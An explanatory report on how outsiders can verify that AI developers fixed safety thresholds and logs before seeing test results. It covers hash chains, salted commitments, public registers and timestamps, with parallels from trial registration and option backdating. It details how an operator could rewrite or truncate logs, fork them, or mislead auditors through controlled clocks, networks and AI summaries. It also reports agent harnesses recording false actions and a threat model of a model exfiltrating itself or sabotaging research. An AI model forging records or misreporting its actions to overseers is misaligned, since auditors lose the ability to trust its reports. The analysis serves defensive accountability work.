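# Proving that AI safety criteria and logs were fixed in advance when the developer controls the auditor's infrastructure

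## What has to be proved, and why the operator's own log does not prove it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Some companies also set a limit beforehand, and hold the model back or add safeguards if it scores above that limit. The limit is meaningful only if the company chose it before seeing the score, because a company that already has the score can set the limit just above it. Outsiders therefore need evidence of when the company wrote the limit down, and similar evidence about its logs of tests, approvals and AI systems' actions, but most of that evidence is stored on the company's own computers.

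In a hypothetical case, a developer announces on 1 May that its new model passed a test of hazardous capability. The developer says it set the limit at 20% on 1 March and ran the test on 10 April, when the model scored 17%. To prove this, it offers a dated document stating the limit and a log of the test run.

Here the developer is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the system under examination and holds its records. The *verifier* is the person or program that checks the evidence, such as an auditor. The operator's *trust domain* is everything it can change without another party's consent, including servers, signing keys, clocks and staff accounts. The document, the log and the clock that dated them are all inside that domain.

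### Six claims in one sentence

The sentence "this was fixed in advance" contains at least six claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the next.

1. The record existed by a certain time. The document with the 20% limit was already there when the test began on 10 April.
2. Nobody made the record later and backdated it. The document bears the date 1 March, but someone could have typed that date on 9 April. A document from 9 April satisfies the first claim and still carries a false date.
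3. The events happened in the stated order. If the developer ran the test in February and logged it under 10 April, the limit came after the score, even though the limit document is perfectly genuine.
4. There is only one version. The developer could have written three documents on 1 March, with limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, and kept them all until it knew which one to show.
5. Nothing is missing. Perhaps the developer ran the test four times and logged only the run with the lowest score.
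6. The record describes what really ran. The log may name the model that the developer released, while the test ran on a weaker one.

Other papers draw similar distinctions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) separates a record's integrity and its existence by a given time from the order of events and from authentic capture, meaning that the record was a true account when it entered the system. Cryptography helps a good deal with the first two and much less with the others. Financial auditors have long distinguished *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) from *completeness* (the books contain every event). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email. It also requires anyone who makes a checkable claim to name the records that would settle it and say who writes each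 of them, which is important here because the developer in the example writes them all.

### Hashes, signatures and hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which serves as the file's fingerprint. According to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), the function must be easy to compute, and finding two different files with the same hash must take an infeasible amount of computing. SHA-256, the function used in most of the systems discussed below, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing "15%" to "20%" in a document produces an entirely different hash. A verifier who holds the hash from 1 March can therefore tell whether a document presented in May is the same one, provided the verifier knows from a source other than the developer that the hash dates from 1 March.

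A digital signature is a tag computed from a file and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signature does not prove when they signed, because the signer fills in the date. Haber and Stornetta, discussing a company that time-stamps documents for its clients, observed that neither hashes nor signatures "in any way prevents a time-stamping service from issuing a false time-stamp". The verifier also needs the right public key. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, a system that signs records of what an AI coding agent had permission to do, points out that the verifier must get this key independently, because a key included with the record cannot establish who had the authority to sign.

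A hash chain protects a sequence of records. Write *r*ᵢ for the content of entry *i*, *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. Then each entry's hash is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

with a fixed, public starting value *h*₀. Every entry stores its predecessor's hash along with its own. If someone edits entry two, its hash changes, and entry three still holds the old one. Checking is mechanical. In the prototype described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), a program replays the chain from a fixed first value and reports the position of the first mismatch. Haber and Stornetta's paper has a good physical comparison in the laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, where tearing one out leaves a mark.

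A hash chain works very well against someone who alters stored entries and leaves the rest of the log alone. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), a software library that logs AI-assisted work in a hash chain, detected all 2,000 random alterations made to test logs (500 each of edits, deletions, insertions and swaps). In *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a plain hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested. The tenth was the last entry in the log, which has no later entry to check it against.

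### Rewriting a log from its second entry

In all of those tests the intruder changed something but did not then hide the change, which an operator can do. Suppose that the developer actually set its limit at 15% on 1 March, so the model failed with 17%. On 29 April an employee with full access to the log server alters the log so that the model passes. The table shows the log's five entries before and after, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones.

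| Entry | True log | Hash | Rewritten log | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (27 February) | Build 7 of the model entered for testing | 3fa1 | Same text | 3fa1 |
| 2 (1 March) | Limit: 15% | 7c1e | Limit: 20% | e940 |
| 3 (10 April, 09:00) | Test starts on build 7 | b25d | Same text | 18c7 |
| 4 (10 April, 17:00) | Score: 17% | 90fe | Same text | 5ab3 |
| 5 (28 April) | Review: over the limit, no release | d46b | Review: under the limit, release | 02f8 |

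The employee first changes the limit in entry two. A check would now fail, because entry two hashes to e940 while entry three still holds 7c1e. So the employee writes e940 into entry three, which changes that entry's hash to 18c7, and writes 18c7 into entry four. Entry five gets entry four's new hash and a new text for the review. Entries three and four are otherwise unchanged. Finally, the employee signs entries two to five again with the company's key and gives each its old date, setting the server's clock back if the signing program can only take the date from there.

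The verifier then runs the check. Every stored hash matches a fresh computation, and every entry contains the hash of the one before it. The signatures are valid under the developer's public key, the numbering has no gaps, and the dates are in order, so the program reports that the log is intact. The employee did not need to break the hash function by finding two files with the same hash. The old hashes could be replaced without detection because no one outside the company had kept a copy of them.

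Rebuilding a log also takes little computing time. In Nakrani's measurements, adding an entry to a log of 100,000 entries took about 39 microseconds. At that rate, rebuilding the whole log from the first entry would take about four seconds on one processor core, not counting signatures.

Nakrani concedes that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain after a change, and that AuditWeave by itself offers no defence. The remedy, which Nakrani leaves to future work, is to lodge the newest hash with an independent party. Other designs from 2026 have the same limitation. *QCIVET* (2026), a framework for checking quantum computing pipelines, calls such a change a "globally consistent rewrite". *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises the actions of AI agents, can detect a privileged rewrite of its whole log only against an external copy of the latest hash. The situation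 in the example is closest to the one that *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes for its own screening tool for genome-editing plans, where the log and the program that verifies it are under the same administrative control. Whoever has that control can rewrite the log from any point.

Ali and colleagues mention an even simpler trick, in which the operator cuts off the end of the log. The remaining entries still form a valid chain, so the check passes. Zhou cut a 600-entry log to 550 entries and to 350, and the local check detected neither cut. The developer in the example could remove entry five, the review that refused the release, this way without recomputing any hashes.

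A better checking program would not help, as a short proof in Zhao's paper shows. The verifier would receive the same five entries whether the developer set the limit at 20% on 1 March and kept an honest log, or set it at 15% and rewrote the log on 29 April. Any rule that uses only those entries must give the same answer in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only answer that is never wrong is "undecidable". Zhao proves this for a model in which the operator may leave events out but never invents them. If the operator can also invent events, the verifier has even more possible histories to consider.

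An operator's own log can, however, be good evidence against the operator, though it cannot by itself show that the limit was set before the score came in. If the log showed that the score came in an hour before the limit was set, a verifier would have good reason to believe it, because an operator has little motive to forge evidence against itself.

Cleverer use of keys does not close the gap. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log that replaces its authentication key with a hash of that key after every entry and destroys the old one. An attacker who seizes the machine in April cannot recover the March keys and so cannot forge March entries. The scheme protects only entries written before the attacker took over, and Schneier and Kelsey say that no measure can protect those written afterwards. But the developer here controlled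 its machine from the first entry, so it can keep a copy of the first key, derive all the others from it and forge any entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses this case, in which an untrusted party is the log's only author and both builds and signs it. It concludes that such a log is tamper-evident only if outsiders audit it often, because a logger who knows that nobody will examine an entry can alter it without being caught.

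Haber and Stornetta also proposed a chain, but theirs was harder to fake because the clients of their time-stamping company kept the certificates. The company linked each client's certificate to those of the clients before and after, so a doubter could telephone the next client and ask to see the link. They wrote that the only fraud left was to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. The developer holds every link in its own log, so a challenger has no other client to ask, and the developer can produce a fake chain of any length in a few seconds.

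An operator can also keep both the original log and the altered one, showing the one with 15% to its internal risk committee and the one with 20% to the auditor. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested forks like this at ten points in a log of 10,000 entries. Without an outside reference, their checks detected none of the forks, because each branch was internally consistent. They detected all ten by comparing the log with hashes already published on a blockchain.

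The log also fails to prove the sixth claim, but for a different reason. Its entries can be false when they are first written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the software "harnesses" that run AI agents and record what they do. It added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness write false records as it worked, leaving out something the model had said or adding something it had not. The chain verified on all 28 records. An outside copy of the hashes would also have matched, because the entries were false from the start and nobody changed them afterwards. *Hearsay* also examined sixteen agent frameworks already in use and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

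Hash chains are still useful. They expose accidental damage and tampering by employees who can reach the log but lack the signing key or the right to rebuild it. They also make an outsider's check much easier. One person outside the company who had noted the value d46b on 28 April would see 02f8 in May and know that the log had changed, but the developer kept the value to itself. As Brömme puts it, a log within the same trust domain "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model".

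### How much the auditor borrows from the operator

So far the verifier has relied on the operator only for files. In real audits, the auditor often works on site with the company's systems as well, because records may be too sensitive or too large to leave the company. The table orders these arrangements by how much the auditor borrows. The numbers in the last column refer to the six claims. From the second row on, they mark the claims that the borrowed item puts in doubt even if good outside evidence exists somewhere.

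| What the auditor uses | What the operator could do with it | Claims in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Only files from the operator, on the auditor's own equipment | Write, date and select the files before handing them over | All six, until outside evidence supports them |
| Also the operator's premises | Stop copies from leaving the building; choose which staff and systems the auditor meets | 4, 5 |
| Also its storage | Change the log between two visits, restore an older state, or serve this auditor a special copy | 3, 4, 5 |
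| Also its clock | Put false times on what the auditor observes; present an old record as a new one | 1, 2, 3 |
| Also its network | Block or delay answers from outside parties, or supply false keys for checking them | 1, 2, 4 |
| Also its AI models | Return summaries that skip or misdescribe awkward records | 5, 6 |

An auditor in the first row, who only receives files, has no proof but has the most ways to get it. Using their own equipment, auditors can check directly with a time-stamping service whether it received the limit document in March, or compare the log's last hash with the one that a regulator received. Each later row removes a way to get proof.

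A developer that controls the auditor's network can mislead the auditor without being noticed. Suppose the developer lodged the hash of its log with an outside service, and the auditor looks it up over the developer's office network. The developer cannot forge the service's signature, but if the auditor also fetched the service's public key over that network, the developer could have substituted its own key and an answer signed with it. Zhou's rule about obtaining keys independently therefore applies to the auditor's tools as much as to the operator's records. Even with the right key, the auditor may receive an older answer that the service really signed, such as one from March, instead of the newest one.

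Nobody can read thousands of pages of agent transcripts in a week, so the auditor relies on an AI model that the operator built and runs to find the passages that matter. Several of these dependencies can occur together. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked for six days on OpenAI's premises from transcripts that the company supplied.

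The auditor may also borrow the computer that runs the verification program, which matters more than anything else the auditor borrows. An operator that controls this computer does not need to rewrite the log. It can leave "Limit: 15%" in entry two and alter what the auditor's program reads or what the screen displays. All six claims then depend on the operator again, whatever evidence exists outside the operator's systems.

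## Committing to criteria before the result is known

The employee who changed the limit from 15% to 20% went undetected because nobody outside the company had a copy of the log's hashes. A developer can make such a change detectable by giving outsiders a hash of its criteria before the test begins. But a hash that still matches afterwards is poor evidence that the developer set a real test in advance if the criteria were too vague for any model to fail, or if the developer already knew roughly what the model would score.

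### What the document must settle

On its own, a limit of 20% commits the developer to very little, because the score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it tools, allowing it several attempts or training it not to refuse. The table uses invented details to show what the developer in the example would have to write down on 1 March, and what it could do later if it left an item out.

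| Item | Entry in the document | What the developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Build 7, with the hash of its weights file | Test a weaker build |
| Test | 100 listed tasks and the grading rules | Drop tasks that the model solved |
| Elicitation | Ten attempts per task, full tool access, two weeks of work by three testers | Stop trying once the score looks comfortable |
| Runs | One official run; the developer reports any run it abandons | Run the test four times and report the lowest score |
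| Pass mark | Score below 20% | Choose the limit after seeing the score |
| Who decides | A named executive, with a named outsider to settle disputes about wording | Let whoever wants the release interpret the rules |
| What follows | At 20% or more, no release until a retest gives a lower score | Release anyway and promise closer monitoring |

The pass mark needs a rule for sampling error as well as a number. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 17% has a standard error of √(0.17 × 0.83 / 100), or about 3.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 24%. If the limit is between 17% and 24%, the model passes when the developer compares the limit with the score and fails when the developer compares it with the top of the interval. Both rules are defensible, so the developer has to choose one beforehand.

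Few published policies are this specific. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine define capability thresholds and seven address elicitation. Only xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk, by contrast, is whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and two honest readers of the same test results could disagree about whether a model has reached it.

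A developer could also commit much earlier than 1 March. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies state the capability level they expect and any risk threshold the model may approach before training starts. They would also state which internal and outside teams will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Outsiders could then compare the plan with what happened. Stating the evaluators' time in advance is especially useful because a developer can lower a score just by giving the testers less time.

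### The commitment scheme

If nothing in the document is dangerous or commercially sensitive, the developer can simply publish it. Test details are often both, however, and a *commitment* lets the developer fix the document now and show it later. The developer draws a random string of 256 bits, called a *salt*, joins it to the front of the document and publishes

*c* = *H*(salt ‖ document).

The developer must send the hash *c* to somebody outside its trust domain on the day it is computed, preferably to a service that can timestamp it. The developer keeps the salt and the exact file, because the commitment cannot be opened without both. After the test, it releases them, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*.

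The scheme is *binding* if the developer cannot feasibly find a different salt and document that give the same *c*. It has this property if the salt has a fixed length, because it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. If the salt could be any length, the string "a91f20%" could be the salt "a91f" followed by the document "20%", or the salt "a91f2" followed by the document "0%", and the developer could decide later which to claim.

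The scheme is *hiding* if people who see *c* learn nothing useful about the document until the developer opens it. The salt provides this property. Suppose the developer hashed, without a salt, a one-line document containing only a build number, a date and a limit. An outsider who guesses the format can try every combination of 50 build numbers, 60 dates and the 1,001 limits from 0.0% to 100.0%. That is about three million candidates, which a computer making a million hashes per second can test in three seconds. The candidate that produces *c* is the document. With a 256-bit salt in front, the outsider would also have to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

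AI developers already use commitments for other purposes. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described software flaws that an Anthropic model had found. They published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs instead of the files themselves, because most of the flaws had not yet been fixed. They relied on the difficulty of recovering an input from its hash. This protects a long and unusual file, but an outsider could discover a one-line limit by hashing guesses until one matched. In a footnote, they acknowledged that a commitment shows little before its author opens it, since the committed files "could be empty".

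### Several commitments, one opened

Binding ties the developer to one document per commitment, but the developer can make as many commitments as it likes. Suppose on 1 March it writes four versions of the criteria, with limits of 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, gives each its own salt and deposits all four hashes with outsiders. Once it knows the model's score, it opens the version with the lowest limit above that score, so a score of 12% leads it to open the 15% version. The developer passes with any score below 25% and appears to have set a demanding limit each time. The hash, salt and date of the opened commitment are all genuine. A set of 101 commitments would cover every whole-number limit from 0% to 100% and take well under a second to compute.

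The remedy is a public register, run by someone other than the developer, that numbers its entries in sequence and shows which test and model each one concerns. The developer must open every entry by a deadline or mark it withdrawn, and a limit that is not in the register does not count. If the four versions are entries 31 to 34, the developer cannot open entry 33 in May without also opening the others or marking them withdrawn. A developer that withdraws three entries on 20 March may have changed its mind, but if it withdraws them on 11 April, the day after the score came in, it has probably been choosing among them. The developer should therefore have to open withdrawn entries too, once there is no longer a reason to keep them secret.

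### Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

Anthropic runs a large public register of commitments, although it covers software flaws rather than safety limits. The company uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software, reports them privately to each project's maintainers, and publishes the details later. On 2 November 2026, its disclosure dashboard listed 7,349 SHA-3-512 hashes (Anthropic, 2026). When Anthropic publishes a finding, it normally releases the exact text it hashed, so anyone can check it against the hash.

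The hashed text has no salt, which is random data added to make the text harder to guess. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields that go into each hash, including the project, the type of flaw, a description and the steps to reproduce it, but no salt. The texts that Anthropic has released don't have one either. One of these, in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · tryghost/ghost* (2026), has only a few sentences about a flaw in the publishing software Ghost, and several of its fields are empty. Even a text this short is practically impossible to guess word for word. An outsider would also need the creation time to the second and the finding's identifier, whose eight characters allow about a trillion combinations if Anthropic draws them at random from 32 symbols. The details therefore probably stay hidden, but only because the text is unpredictable. A developer that used the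 same format for a one-line safety limit would have much weaker protection.

The dates are a bigger problem. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, another record of the Ghost flaw, the commitment date is 15 February 2026, but the hashed text contains a creation time of 14 May. Anthropic therefore computed this hash at least 88 days after the commitment date, and long after Ghost's maintainers released a fix on 16 February. This does not mean that Anthropic lied about finding the flaw in February, but the hash cannot prove the February date. The maintainers can vouch for it because, according to the same record, they acknowledged the report on 15 February.

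Anthropic (2026) originally promised more, writing when it opened the ledger on 22 May that a finding's "existence and commitment date can be proved without revealing its content". The warning in the November version is more accurate. A hash on a company's own web page shows that the text existed by the time an outsider first saved a copy of that page. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a public mailing list on 23 May that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries. The message is good evidence of the ledger's size that day, but it does not include the hashes, so a verifier would need a saved copy of the ledger to date a particular finding.

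Anthropic's rule against removing hashes makes selective opening easier to see. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted 2,736 entries after an update in August, of which Anthropic had marked 245 withdrawn (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). When Anthropic withdraws an entry before publication, it shows only the hash and date, so outsiders cannot tell what the entry contained. Anthropic gives ordinary reasons for withdrawing an entry, such as a retracted finding, a flaw that someone had already reported, or an edit that produced a new hash. This is a minor weakness in a register of software flaws, but in a register of safety limits, a developer could use the same rule to withdraw the 10%, 15% and 25% versions and never show them.

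Anthropic also doesn't claim that the ledger is complete. It covers findings that the company has reported or plans to report. In November, Anthropic counted 37,966 candidate flaws, about five times the number of entries. An earlier check by Garrity (2026), *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found that the ledger was missing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had already discussed in public. The November version includes it.

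Publishing a finding does not always let others check the commitment to it. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes a flaw that the company revealed on 2 June but omits the hashed text, because that text mentions other findings that are still secret. A developer can avoid this by committing to each document separately and keeping references to other secrets out of it.

An opened entry shows that Anthropic did not change its report after the hash became public, which is useful to maintainers and to people who check Anthropic's claims about its models. The ledger does not prove that the printed dates are correct, what unopened entries contain, or that no other findings exist.

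### Rehearsing the test

A developer can cheat even if it registers only one commitment and the date is reliable. Suppose it runs the test privately in February, sees a score of 17%, then sets a limit of 20% and commits to it on 1 March. The official run on 10 April produces the expected result. The commitment proves that the developer set the limit before the official run, but the developer lets everyone assume that it also set the limit before it knew the score.

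An outsider can make it harder for the developer to rehearse the test by writing the tasks and keeping them secret until the developer has registered its criteria. More cryptography applied to the criteria document will not help, because the document is genuine even if the developer rehearsed. The developer can still practise on similar tasks of its own, so secrecy makes rehearsal less accurate but does not rule it out. Once the tasks have run on the developer's machines, its logs may contain them, so the outsider needs new tasks for the next test.

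First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, tried both a loose and a strict arrangement in 2026. The organisers posted ten problems on 5 February, together with their own solutions in encrypted form, and released the solutions on 14 February. The encrypted file worked much like a commitment. It let the organisers show that they had answers before anyone else sent any in, and it kept the answers from the contestants. (A hash is safer for this purpose, because with some ciphers a dishonest author can prepare a file that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys.)

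Encrypting the answers did not control what the contestants did. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model was still being trained that week and solved more problems as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that its process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". Of the items in the table above, the company had not fixed the model, the elicitation or the number of runs in advance. It also changed its assessment of its proof for the second problem, which it at first thought was probably correct and later decided was wrong.

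Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that an archived copy of the first problem's author's website contained a sketch of a proof, and that a nearly identical proof for the ninth problem already existed. Anyone who holds secret test items has to search for earlier versions before relying on their secrecy.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers took over the testing for the second batch. Contestants handed over complete programs that could call only publicly available AI models. Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran each program on a new rented machine under their own account, gave it the ten problems with no further human help, and allowed it 24 hours. Around 30 mathematicians then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and seven of the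 ten problems received at least one passing solution. Every contestant had agreed in advance, as the organisers required, to let them publish all the answers, logs and code.

The people who wrote the problems tested them on several AI models before the contest. To avoid leaks, they used only a service that promised not to keep the questions. They left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which OpenAI later entered in the contest, because it was not available on those terms.

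*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the requirement for public models excluded Google's specialised mathematics system and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that OpenAI was the only large company to take part. Such a requirement would be a bigger problem for a safety test, since the model that matters most is usually one that the developer has not released. The organisers controlled the problems, the programs and the number of runs, but they reached the models over the internet, on the companies' own servers, so they had to trust the companies about which model answered.

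### What registration changed in medicine

Medicine has been fixing criteria in advance for much longer. A clinical trial usually measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and some may improve by chance alone. Researchers are therefore supposed to name one *primary outcome* beforehand and judge the treatment by it. Since 2000 they have been able to record it in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register run by the US government.

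In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials from before and after that change. All of them tested drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease and were funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. The trial researchers had registered all the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which the trial researchers might have presented as the main result if they had been free to choose.

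The study only compared two periods, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved over those decades, which left new drugs less room to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin found that changes in industry funding and placebo use did not account for the difference. The size of the drop and the twelve trials that succeeded only on other measures make it likely that free choice of outcomes had inflated the earlier results.

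Registration works less well when nobody compares the register with the publication. In *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues took all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in 2015 and compared the reported outcomes with those in the register or the trial's protocol. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their registered primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The team judged that 58 of the trials needed a correction and wrote to the journal about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, with some journals publishing every letter and others none.

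All five journals had endorsed reporting standards that forbid undeclared changes of outcome, and any reader could see the registered outcomes. But nobody had both the duty to compare registered outcomes with reported ones and the power to act on a mismatch. A register of AI safety limits would need someone with both, preferably checking before the developer releases the model, because a correction 99 days after release would do little good.

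### Revised thresholds and disputed wording

AI developers' safety frameworks are their closest equivalent to registered outcomes. These published policies state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Companies revise them often, and all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. Revision is reasonable because tests and threats change, but it makes the claim "the model met our framework" incomplete unless the developer names the version. The relevant version is the one in force when the test began.

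Anthropic made one of the largest changes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped this commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Still, his explanation shows why outsiders want proof that the criteria were fixed in advance, since the same company sets the limit, runs the test and loses money if the model fails.

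Outsiders can judge a revision only if someone has kept the old text. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose Watchtower site tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. METR's comparison is also a partial archive, because it quotes passages from numbered versions of the policies, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's, which was in force before the change. Neither group depends on the developers to preserve the record. A developer could help by registering the hash of each full version on the day it takes effect, so that anyone who kept a copy could prove it was authentic and complete.

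A company can also change how it interprets its criteria without changing the text. Gallagher gives an example from xAI, which published an unusually clear limit in August 2025. The company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google had promised new evaluations after any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and later said it had carried out more. The text stayed the same in both cases, so a commitment hash would still have matched.

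The most detailed argument over wording concerns OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which forbids the company to release a model rated "high" until it has put safeguards in place. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the framework (Fortune, 2026). Critics read the framework as requiring safeguards at this level against both misuse by people and *misalignment*, in which the model pursues aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI introduced extensive measures against misuse. According to Gallagher, it acknowledged in its safety report that its other measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

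OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for a model that also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without help. In the safety report, OpenAI justifies joining the two conditions by arguing that skill at hacking removes one obstacle for a model that tries to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research, but that the model would also need long-range autonomy to succeed. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability or was inclined to make such an attempt.

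The critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who write about AI safety, concluded that the text was unambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published months before the release, supports their conclusion. It described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and its summary did not mention autonomy as a further condition. Because the commentary was published before the dispute began, the commentator could not have tailored this reading to it.

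OpenAI may well be right about the danger, since a model that cannot work alone for long is less able to sabotage anything. But its argument is a weak defence of a prior commitment, because the company explained the extra condition publicly only when it had a model to release, and outsiders cannot check what it had privately intended. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards also depend on a threshold for long-range autonomy, and the company conceded that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes.

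Gallagher observes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. A developer can name an outside arbiter in the committed document to rule on the meaning of the text within a fixed number of days and before any release. The document can also adopt the contract-law rule that an ambiguous term counts against the party that wrote it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to apply the stricter reading in February. It could have written the autonomy condition into the next version, for models it had not yet tested.

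## Proving when a record existed without trusting the operator's clock

A hash of the criteria is useful only if the verifier knows when the developer produced it, which the developer's own clock cannot prove. Outside services can date the hash, but most supply only half of the evidence needed to show that the criteria came before the results.

### Upper and lower time bounds

An *upper time bound* is evidence that a record existed no later than a given moment. The developer can get one by putting data derived from the record somewhere outside its control. For example, if it emails the hash of its criteria to a regulator on 1 March and the regulator keeps the email, that email is evidence that the criteria existed by that date.

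A *lower time bound* is evidence that someone made a record no earlier than a given moment. The record has to contain something that nobody could have known before then. Kidnappers use the same method when they photograph a hostage holding the day's newspaper. They could not have taken the picture before the paper came out, but they could have taken it at any time since. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) states both principles at the start.

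Timestamping services put an upper bound on when a record was created. Haber and Stornetta pointed out in 1991 that an author may write a document long before having it stamped, so a timestamp is in general evidence only that nobody backdated the document. That is enough for the criteria, because the developer gains nothing by making them look newer than they are, but it is not enough for the test result. A timestamp of 10 April on the score shows that the developer had the score by 10 April, which would also be true if the developer had run the test in February and chosen the limit afterwards.

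Write *U*(criteria) for the latest time at which the developer could have written the criteria, and *L*(test) for the earliest time at which it could have started the test. The evidence proves the order only if

*U*(criteria) < *L*(test).

Two timestamps give *U*(criteria) and *U*(test). Comparing those two values never proves the order, however far apart they are.

### Backdated stock options

An author can backdate a record by at most the gap between the date on it and its upper time bound. Research on executive pay shows how people use that gap. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant, so a company that picks the grant date in retrospect can pick a day when the shares were cheap. Before August 2002, US executives could often wait until after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant,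 so a grant dated February might have no upper bound from outside the company until the next year.

Erik Lie's *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005) examined 5,977 grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. Share prices did unusually badly before unscheduled grants and unusually well afterwards. Part of this pattern came from market-wide movements, which executives are very unlikely to be able to forecast, so Lie concluded that companies had chosen at least some of the grant dates retroactively.

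From 29 August 2002, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required executives to report stock option grants within two business days. In *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern around Executive Stock Option Grants?*, Heron and Lie (2007) found that the price pattern was much weaker after the change. It vanished for grants reported within one day and, for the rest, tended to grow with the reporting delay. Their later study, *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?* (2009), covered 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies. They estimated that 23% of unscheduled grants priced at market were backdated or otherwise manipulated before the rule, and 10% after it. Under the new rule, the share was about 7% for grants reported on time and about 20% for those reported late.

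Companies still wrote the grant date themselves under the new rule, but those that reported on time had only a couple of days of share prices to choose from. A developer that deposits its criteria on the day it writes them has equally little room to backdate them. If it deposits them on 9 April under the date 1 March, it could have written or changed them at any time in those 39 days.

### Linked timestamps and newspapers

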